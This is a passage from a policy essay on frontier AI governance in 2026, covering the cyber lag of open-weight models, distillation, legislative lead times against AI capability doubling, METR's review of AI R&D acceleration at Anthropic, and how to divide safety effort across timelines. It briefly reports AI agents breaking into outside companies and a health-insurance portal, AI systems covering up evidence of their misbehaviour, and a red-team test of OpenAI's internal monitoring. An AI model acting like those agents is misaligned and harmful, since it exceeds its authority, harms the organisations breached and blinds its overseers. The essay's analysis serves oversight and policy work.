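AISI's figures fell, but Epoch AI's more recent cyber figure is near the top of AISI's 2026 range, so together they don't show a steadily closing gap. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two April 2026 models that brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

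The lag is also greater for exploiting flaws than for finding them. In tests by the Chinese company Z.ai, its model GLM-5.3 slightly outperformed Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* in the newsletter The Batch. But it scored 54% on a test of exploiting them, against 78% for Mythos 5. In July, American and British government testers tried another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on 41 exploitation tasks. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable closed models did so 20 times on average with their safeguards off.

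Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. It admitted that it could not control what people did with the model afterwards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reported that in the summer of 2025 OpenAI delayed an open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, because it could not retract the weights. OpenAI published an open-weight model that August. A short delay can reveal faults in the model, but two weeks gives the people it might be used against very little time to prepare.

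Permanence also helps honest users. Nobody can cut them off overnight, as happened to Fable 5's customers, and they can run the model without sending their data to anyone. After OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, because safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. But a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because many hospitals lack the skilled engineers that Hugging Face has.

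### How much distillation narrows the gap

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer still has those answers if the stronger model is later withdrawn. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way for competing models in authoritarian countries, so one of Fable 5's classifiers looks for them.

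It is uncertain how many months distillation saves, but GLM-5.3 suggests that developers can also narrow the gap in other ways. Z.ai used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and improved it through further training, largely by rewarding it for completing tasks in simulated workspaces. The model's score for exploiting flaws rose from 24% to 54%, and Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3* says its cyber ability developed faster than the company expected. This suggests that a developer can make large gains in a dangerous skill without copying other models' answers to questions about it, although the report on the model's training does not rule out that Z.ai also used other models' outputs.

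Restricting a model's answers also limits what others can copy from it. Someone who asks Fable 5 how to attack a system gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so a model trained on those answers learns the weaker model's skill. Copying Fable 5's general reasoning might still help indirectly. Better protection against distillation would probably lengthen closed models' lead somewhat, but it can't make a restricted release last indefinitely.

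### What caution has cost

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how much revenue these measures cost. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, which was more than a fifth of its time as the newest Fable model, because Anthropic had released its successor, Fable 5.1, by early September. The share of revenue lost was probably smaller, since many customers could use Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

OpenAI says that securing its research brought "great cost and delays". It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company with a fixed supply of chips would get about a sixth less monitored work done. Companies also face pressure from competitors. In July Anthropic dropped a plan to remove Fable 5 from all its subscriptions and included it in the Max and Team Premium plans. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes the change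 mainly to the rival GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had planned the removal because computing capacity was scarce, not for safety reasons, but the reversal shows how soon a company suffers for offering less than its rival.

The burden on users is very uneven. In Anthropic's early data, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions but diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own protein designers, and that nine of the 14 targets in one study had produced strong candidates. Most biologists could not use that ability at first. People who think delay leads to deaths would consider this lack of access the most serious harm, though faster design shortens only part of the path to a new drug.

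Some of the harm came from how Anthropic applied its limits. It had also covertly restricted Fable 5's capabilities, and it reversed this within days after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users who don't know about a restriction may trust a deliberately weakened answer when they could have switched to another model.

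### How the best choice changes with the speed of progress

The measured lag compares today's open models with older closed ones, but a defender needs to know how long open models will take to match the newest closed model. If open models gain 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which was the frontier's pace in August, they will close an eight-point gap in about six months. If they gain 30 points a year, they will close it in about three months.

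Suppose attackers do steady damage from the day they get a capable model until defenders have adapted, and that adapting takes a year from the start of a restricted release. A six-month head start then prevents half the damage, and a three-month one prevents a quarter. In the fast case, if open developers speed up too, the head start shrinks. A single company then prevents less damage by restricting its release, and a rule that also covers open-weight models becomes more important. The American government's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight models. If only the leading companies speed up, defenders keep their six months, but by then the frontier will be 16 points ahead of open models, twice the present gap. Each restricted model would then give its few approved users a larger advantage over everyone else.

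Publishing the weights of a model with new dangerous abilities makes more sense if AI improves slowly. Honest users can then benefit from the model for years before a better one replaces it, and hospitals and utilities have time to prepare for the next one. If AI improves quickly, a better model may replace it within months, so permanent access to it is worth less, but a hospital still needs just as long to secure its computers. At either speed, withholding the model protects hardly anyone if others have already published an equally capable one.

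Whether progress is fast or slow, it makes sense to release models that stay on the developer's servers to a few organisations first and widen access as tests succeed. But this caution costs companies more commercially when progress is faster. A month's delay takes up a twelfth of a model's lead if the lead lasts a year, and a third if it lasts three months. Companies will therefore be most tempted to skip the narrow stage when new dangers are appearing fastest. Strict safeguards can replace part of the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5 early with safeguards it admitted were too broad, which it could relax later without recalling the model.

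## Will warning come in time to make a law?

A company can restrict a release within days, but that achieves little if its rivals don't follow. Only a law can bind every developer at once, and legislators usually want to see a danger before they vote. Whether the law comes in time depends on how far AI advances between the first clear sign of danger and the day the law takes effect.

### How far AI gets while a law is being made

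If a measured ability doubles every d months and a law takes L months, the ability grows 2^(L/d)-fold in that time. If the law takes two years, an ability that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human programmer would need. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released since 2024, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

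The newsletter Understanding AI lists enough of METR's estimates to check this. GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024, so the length of tasks models could do doubled about every six months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which means the length doubled every 3.4 months after o1.

Epoch AI found a similar break in three of the four measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves fit each measure well, so Epoch AI can't give a precise growth rate.

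The time it takes to make a law is easier to establish.

| Law | Start | Takes effect | Months | Growth if the ability doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3-fold | 11-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 9-fold | 78-fold |
| SB 53, counted from the vetoed SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 10-fold | 95-fold |
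| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | Over 150-fold | Over 24,000-fold |

The EU row is unfair, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators settled those rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they took effect 32 months after its release. The model behind the original ChatGPT could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-5, which OpenAI released five days after the rules took effect, could do tasks that take three hours. The length of task that models could do therefore grew about 360-fold while Europe was writing and phasing in the rules.

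California needed only a year for SB 53, partly because the legislature had already debated the subject in 2024, and partly because the law requires little beyond published safety plans and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Even so, the longest time horizon METR had measured grew about ninefold between December 2024 and December 2025, from 40 minutes for o1 to roughly six hours for GPT-5.2.

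Congress has no frontier AI law of this kind to amend. A bill introduced when the new Congress sits in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028 if it moved at California's pace. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

### How early a trigger has to trip

Reversing the formula shows that legislators have to start by the time AI reaches D/2^(L/d), where D is the dangerous level, L is the time a law takes and d is the doubling time. Suppose they feared AI that could complete, on its own, software projects that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If a law takes two years and the doubling time is four months, they would have to start when models could handle 2.6-hour tasks. Models passed that point in the summer of 2025. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, they would have to start at under an hour and a half, and with seven months, at 15 hours.

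Legislators could also use the wrong doubling time. If they assume four months when setting the trigger and the true figure is seven, the law is ready 18 months before anyone needs it. If they assume seven and the true figure is four, the danger arrives ten months before the law. When the two are equally likely, the early trigger is better as long as a month without protection does more than about 1.75 times as much harm as a month of an unnecessary law. A duty to report incidents easily meets that condition, but a rule that keeps useful models off the market might not.

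Progress may also speed up while the bill is in committee. If the doubling time is seven months in the first year and 3.5 in the second, the ability grows 35-fold over the two years, about three times what legislators would have expected if the doubling time had stayed at seven months.

Halving the time a law takes reduces the margin from 64 to 8. Doubling the time AI ability takes to double has the same effect, which is the case for pacing. A legislature can shorten the legal delay by passing the law in advance and letting an agency apply it when a model crosses a threshold. If the agency needs three months, AI ability less than doubles while it acts.

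The formula is limited because time horizons measure software work, which is only a rough guide to what a model could do for an attacker, and because new dangers don't always arrive along a smooth curve. Mythos Preview's jump in cyber ability, for example, came earlier than a trend line would have predicted. A margin calculated from a trend is therefore a minimum.

### How visible the acceleration was

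All of this assumes that someone notices when the trigger is met. The most important change of the past year happened inside companies, and the public learned of it late.

METR staff studied internal data at Anthropic for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the code that research teams produced, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

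METR's main estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores alone had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

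METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more data came in. Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR considers such reports hard to interpret.

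Outsiders could hardly have measured this from public models. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at those could still argue that Mythos was a one-time jump and the underlying pace had not changed. Anthropic's unreleased models, three of which it completed between July and October, ruled that out. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration.

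There were public clues in June, when Anthropic reported that its engineers were each adding eight times as much code per day as before, though it warned that this almost certainly overstated their gain in productivity. A month later, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated what the figure implied for research (Kwa, 2026). Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. But if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, researchers' output had more than doubled in every economic model Kwa tried. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed, and the assumption about code quality is a big one. Even if output did more than double, progress may not have sped up as much, since extra work may yield less and less.

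Anthropic's own reports gave a weaker signal. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The staff survey behind that conclusion was small, and its questions were too coarse. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could replace researchers.

The next report came out on 14 August and still rated the risk from automated research "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) points out that the best task-based tests had saturated by then. Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can't measure further improvement, so a trigger tied to it will never trip.

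METR also saw the private version of the August report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The central number differs by only a few hundredths between the two versions, but a legislator would draw very different conclusions from them.

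Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the exact causes would give rivals a road map and so make the risk worse (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

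That is a reasonable ground for keeping the evidence from competitors, but not from governments, which can read secret documents. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company. The confidential reports that Winter and Bullock want would give officials the same material without a subpoena.

The dispute matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold at which AI doubles the overall rate of AI progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that by October Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

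On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy allows either basis. The lead-time arithmetic also supports counting expectations, since a threshold that requires full observation is triggered too late. But relying on expectations let Anthropic declare the threshold met without conceding that METR was right about its existing models. Because the evidence is redacted, outsiders cannot determine whether METR was right.

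METR estimates that the faster trend began around October 2025, so the public had no independent account of it for about 13 months. L should include that delay. A law made at California's speed would have come 25 months after the faster trend began.

### What happened after each warning of 2026

| Warning | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview finds thousands of unknown software flaws, April | President Trump's order on early government access to models, June | About two months |
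| The same | Anthropic's draft law on compulsory testing, June | About two months |
| OpenAI's agents break into outside companies, public by late July | Amodei's call for a slowdown, 12 September | At least six weeks |
| The same | METR's president, Chris Painter, gives written testimony to the US Senate, 30 September | At least nine weeks |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian health-insurance data portal, June | Australia's government learns of it, September | About three months |

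Congress had passed no law on frontier models in response to any of these by early December.

The executive branch acted fastest, partly because it asked for so little. The June order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government see top models up to 30 days before release, and it said it was not requiring licenses. Days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models off the market. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework. Such powers let a government act within a week, but they keep companies from knowing the rules in advance and make it impossible for voters to judge them.

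The Australian case shows how long a warning can take to reach the people who need it. Existing laws might not have helped. California's 15-day rule covers incidents involving death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and an agent that quietly enters a database may cause none of these. Warnings may also get harder to see. In October METR reported that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect the tools that record what agents do as carefully as their most critical security systems. The same month it published the results of a three-week test in which one of its own staff and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

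Under the EU's AI Act as passed, most duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect. The high-risk rules were written before ChatGPT, and with a December 2027 start they would take effect nearly seven years after the Act was first proposed.

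### Why Amodei waited until June

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei moves from supporting transparency laws to supporting binding tests, and explains why he didn't do so earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic already thought AI might one day help make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but it didn't know what form the risks would take, how to test for them or which precautions would work. A law written then would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers.

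He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until they are no longer easy to manage. He also draws on Anthropic's experience with its safety policy. When the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, the ones that mattered little tended to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks weren't on the list. It is much harder for a legislature to rewrite a statute than for a company to rewrite its own policy.

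Anthropic first backed disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, planning to use the disclosed information to design narrower laws later. Mythos Preview led Amodei to conclude that it was time for those narrower laws. He now wants tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release only over those dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. He expects to ask for stricter rules if AI comes to look less like aircraft and more like the raw material for nuclear weapons.

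The reasoning about 2024 is good, and the essay's best evidence for it is the 95% figure, though that is an insider's impression and not a measurement. But Amodei also writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses. If so, a legislature that waits until the risks are undeniable has waited too long by his own account. He partly admits this, worrying that the first government actions are "at least a year out of step". At a doubling time of 3.5 months, a year is an 11-fold difference. New York's disclosure law, which Anthropic supported, takes effect in January 2027, about half a year after Amodei wrote that such laws were not enough.

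A statute written in 2024 could have avoided part of this problem by establishing testers and letting them choose the tests. Winter and Bullock's proposal does roughly that, and two existing laws do something similar for the level of a threshold. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change, without a new Act, the amount of computing that marks a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. California's SB 53 tells a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, though the agency can only recommend changes to the legislature.

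### Rules made too early

The opposite mistake is to make a rule before anyone understands the technology and then keep it. Winter and Bullock's example was the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies feared that digital tape would let people make perfect copies of copies without limit. Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to build in a system that blocked second-generation copies, and to pay a royalty on each recorder and each blank tape or disc. The Act didn't cover ordinary computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that it didn't cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because the Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive.

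The Act is still in force. It has done little harm, because hardly anyone uses the machines it regulates. But it did nothing about the copying that transformed the industry, because Congress had defined the problem by the device. A law that defines frontier AI by the computing used in training could fail in the same way, because developers can get more ability out of the same computing each year and may do more of the work after training.

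Nuclear power is an example of a more harmful failure. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. They also require operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limits. Critics say this cancels out savings, because any safety measure a plant can afford comes to count as reasonable. Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. Reactors that were never built would have prevented more. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began work in 1975, but Congress did not tell it until 2024 to rewrite its mission so that it wouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

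This is weaker evidence against early rules than people claim. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil shock also killed reactor orders. The rules that critics blame most came late, many of them after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The history shows that regulators easily tighten rules after a scare but struggle to loosen them. That should worry people who plan to wait for an AI accident before legislating at least as much as people who want to legislate now.

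The sunset clauses that Frazier wants in AI laws are meant to solve this. Their record is mixed.

- Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.
- The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons had a ten-year limit, and it expired in 2004.
- A 1998 ban on taxing internet access was supposed to last three years. Congress kept extending it and made it permanent in 2016.
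- A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information on cyberattacks lapsed in September 2025, during a budget fight that had nothing to do with it. Congress revived it about six weeks later.

These well-known cases aren't a fair sample, but they suggest that an expiry date rarely prompts a calm review of the evidence. Mostly, it means that supporters need a majority to keep the law, instead of opponents needing one to repeal it. Texas gets more out of sunset clauses because a standing commission examines each agency, usually every 12 years, and advises the legislature whether to keep it. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies outright.

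An AI law with an expiry date could also expire too soon. Suppose a federal law took effect in January 2028 and expired after five years. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord divided into presidential terms gives a 37% chance that transformative AI comes after January 2033. In that case the law would lapse before the event it was written for, perhaps after several quiet years had persuaded legislators they didn't need it.

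The EU's postponement suggests another option, which is to delay a duty before it starts. Legislators find this easier than repealing the duty once companies have hired people to comply with it and regulators have built careers on enforcing it. A law keeps that option open for longer if it sets a threshold well above today's models and costs developers nothing until they cross it. The idle months in the trigger calculation then cost little more than the agency's salaries.

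If Congress wants an expiry date, it should probably put it on the power to block a model and not on the duty to report. The power to block would do the most damage if the danger turned out to be small. Reporting would be a much smaller burden, and legislators would need the reports to decide whether to renew the power to block.

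## How much safety work should assume that little time is left?

A legislature can pass a law now that takes effect only when a model crosses some threshold, but safety work uses people, money and computing power from the start, which makes them unavailable for other projects. A researcher who spends the next two years finding faults in current models will have helped if transformative AI arrives in 2029, while one who spends ten years founding a new field will probably have helped only if transformative AI arrives later, but may then have helped far more.

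### A rule for dividing the effort

Suppose that each doubling of effort on a case does the same amount of good, so the tenth researcher adds much less than the first. The benefit then grows with the logarithm of the effort. Let p be the probability of a case, m the good that a doubling of effort does if that case comes true, and x the share of effort the case receives. A funder wants the largest possible value of

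p₁m₁ log x₁ + p₂m₂ log x₂

The best split makes the last unit of effort equally useful in both cases, which happens when p₁m₁/x₁ = p₂m₂/x₂. Here p is the probability of a case, m is the difference that effort makes in it, and x is the effort it gets. Each case should therefore get effort in proportion to p times m.

Toby Ord, in an essay for Forethought, puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. If safety work does equal good in this fast case and in the slower one, the fast case should get 20% of the total effort. If work does three times as much good in the fast case, weighting by probability gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the fast case and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the slower one, so the fast case should get 0.6/1.4, or 43%. It should get half only if work there does four times as much good.

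Under this rule, moderate errors in the multiplier do little harm. A funder who uses a multiplier of three when the true figure is one in effect wastes 11% of the budget, and one who uses one when the true figure is three wastes about 13%. But a funder who uses ten when the true figure is one in effect wastes 43%.

Ord calls it hedging to give the fast case somewhat more effort than its probability warrants. If returns to effort diminish slowly or not at all, the hedge becomes a bet. The table shows the fast case's share of effort, with its probability still at one in five.

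| How much more effort counts in the fast case | Each doubling does equal good | Benefit grows with the square root of effort | Returns don't diminish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 times | 43% | 36% | 0% |
| 5 times | 56% | 61% | 100% |
| 10 times | 71% | 86% | 100% |

In the last column, raising the multiplier from 3.9 to 4.1 would move the whole budget from one case to the other, and nobody can estimate the multiplier that precisely. Returns almost certainly diminish, if only because there are few experienced safety researchers to hire.

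An inflated multiplier can also commit most of today's budget to the fast case. People usually give that case extra weight because it is neglected. If transformative AI takes until 2040, governments and many new researchers will have worked on its dangers by then. Suppose these latecomers put as much effort into the slow case as everyone supplies today. The rule then applies to both budgets combined, so even with no multiplier the fast case should get 20% of the total, which is 40% of today's budget. A funder who then triples the weight of the fast case because it is neglected would give it 86% of today's budget, having counted the neglect twice.

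### Work that takes many years

People who join the field in 2035 can't do work that was needed earlier, such as founding a field in 2027. Ord thinks that governments, academics and the wider public do too little to prepare for advanced AI arriving early. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus on that possibility too much, and may have moved from hedging against it to betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody can see the full range of their work.

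The slow projects Ord has in mind include founding a research field or an organisation, building a movement, doing foundational research, taking a PhD and rising through the ranks of a government. They can grow for years after someone starts them. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

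Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including the time spent finding a publisher and then readers. With a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an impact should stick with it about half the time.

That guess depends heavily on the forecast and on the multiplier. Suppose a book helps only in the slow case, while a quick project does equal work in both. On Ord's forecast, the book has to do 1.25 times as much good in the slow case as the quick project to match it overall. If effort counts three times as much in the fast case, the book has to do 1.75 times as much. If the chance of the fast case is also one in two, it has to do four times as much. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than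 the next best, so some slow projects would meet even the fourfold requirement. But someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts should start far fewer slow projects than Ord recommends.

### Measures that help in one case and harm in the other

The rule treats the two cases separately, but some measures help in one case and do harm in the other. Ord's example is American controls on chip exports to China. In the fast case, they may keep Chinese developers short of computing power at the decisive moment. By 2035, however, China will have had 13 years of strong incentives to build its own chip industry, and the controls may have helped it to get ahead. Ord says the White House considered this while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

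If the fast case has a one in five chance and is given triple weight, such a measure is worth taking when its harm in the slow case is less than three quarters of its benefit in the fast one. Without the extra weight, the harm has to be less than a quarter of the benefit. A government that supports the controls therefore needs a view on timelines as well as on China.

The same reasoning applies to smaller choices. Ord advises people who take the slow case seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments, since those leaders may be gone by the time advanced AI arrives.

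### How much more effort counts in the fast case

Some readers of Ord's essay replied that most people should still focus on the fast case, because it is more dangerous and work aimed at it would transfer well if AI takes longer. The newsletter essay *Timelines to what?* offers two reasons to give the fast case extra weight, drawn from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on the dangers, and people can aim their work better because they probably already know which companies, techniques and politicians will matter.

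The essay weights each period by the share of important decisions about AI that fall in it. Greenblatt's rough figures are 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The first figure is lower than the 25% chance he gives that AI will do all AI research by September 2028, because some crucial decisions, such as how to use the new systems, will come after that point.

The example is a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year until 2036 and have no effect afterwards. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two choices would be equally good, since five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness equal seven years without the degree. By Greenblatt's figures, the degree wins by 63 points to 60. The essay then triples the weight of the years before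 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third, which raises the share of the years before 2029 to 44% of the total weight. With these weights, going straight to work wins by 90 points to 63.

Going straight to work wins if the multiplier on the early years is above 1.2. If the degree kept its full value after 2036 and those years kept their full weight, the multiplier would have to exceed about 2.3. The essay takes its multiplier of three from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question, and concedes that the figure may be "totally wrong". That is weak evidence for advising against a degree, though a multiplier above 1.2 is much easier to believe than one of three.

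Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, also considers how good the future would be if AI didn't take over the world, which both calculations leave out. The better that future would be, the more preventing a takeover is worth. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chances of four things going right in that future, depending on when AI automates AI research. The table gives Taylor's estimates and the products of both sets.

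| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes nearly all power | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| People with good enough values have influence | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They reflect well and cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| Value of the future, Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Value of the future, MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

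(The published note gives Taylor's last product as 0.14, but the four percentages multiply to 0.16.) MacAskill's estimates are about a quarter of Taylor's, but both put the best prospects in 2035. Institutions would have had eight more years to prepare than in 2027, and AI would probably improve more gradually once it took over the research. The estimates fall by 2045 largely because Taylor gives China a 50% chance of a decisive lead over every other country by then, up from 10% in 2027, and thinks such a lead would result in extreme concentration of power about half the time.

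By these estimates, someone working to prevent a takeover should concentrate on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk by 30% to 55% more in 2027 than in 2035. Applying that adjustment to Ord's example cuts a threefold multiplier to about two, and the fast case's share from 43% to between 33% and 37%. Taylor and MacAskill call their note rough and say that on another day they might have put 2027 first.

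Their practical advice depends on what a person has to offer. Experienced researchers and policy experts who can start now should work on the fast case, where skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should give more weight to the 2035 case, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and because a slower transition might let them pay for research done by AI systems. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, should give more weight to the 2045 case.

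Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests the simpler rule of planning for about the 30th percentile of one's forecast. That is roughly 2029 under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord reproduced, and roughly 2033 under Ord's own. The rule suits an individual who can do only one thing. A large funder doesn't need to choose a single date, because it can support work for several.

### Earlier models of when to spend

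In 2014 the question looked different because most experts thought the danger was decades away. A survey of 174 of them had put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* compared planners to nearsighted people, who can't make out the shape of a distant threat. A researcher might spend ten years on the wrong problem, or on one that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

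Ord argued in 2014 that some work is more useful the earlier it is done. Correcting a mistaken course, acquiring skills and recruiting people all have longer to produce benefits if they happen early, and an hour spent on recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, with each step depending on the one before. Ord therefore recommended about a decade of building up people and resources, followed by more direct research. That decade ended in 2024, so the 2014 argument now supports direct work. Ord's 2026 case for slow projects depends on the chance that the danger is still far off.

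*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how quickly a single funder should spend its money. The funder can save, earning interest, or spend on research and on influence over AI developers. In the model, the chance that things go well rises along an S-shaped curve, so the first spending achieves little, the middle stretch achieves a lot, and further spending adds less again. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030.

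| How hard it is to make AI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

People funding work on AI risk were then spending at most 3% of their money a year. If the problem is hard and AGI is far off, a funder should save until it can afford to spend at the level where extra money makes the most difference. If AGI is close, it has to spend whatever it can. A funder that spent 35% of its remaining money each year would have less than a fifth left after four years, ignoring interest.

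The logarithmic rule is less reliable if the returns to safety work follow an S-shaped curve. If a half-finished alignment method is worthless, a small funder may do better by concentrating on either fast or slow progress than by hedging. Cook and Corlouer nevertheless found that it seldom makes sense to bet on slow progress while expecting fast progress. It does so only when the chances of success are poor at first but rise steeply within a few decades, and the risk of some other catastrophe in the meantime is low.

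They also found a large benefit in saving money to spend after a clear final warning. A funder that knew six months ahead that AGI was coming, and could spend a tenth of its money in that time, did 36% better than one with no warning. A year's warning and the ability to spend a fifth of the money raised the gain to 56%. But savings can be lost. The paper named the FTX Foundation among the main funders in October 2022, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt the next month.

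### What Anthropic spends

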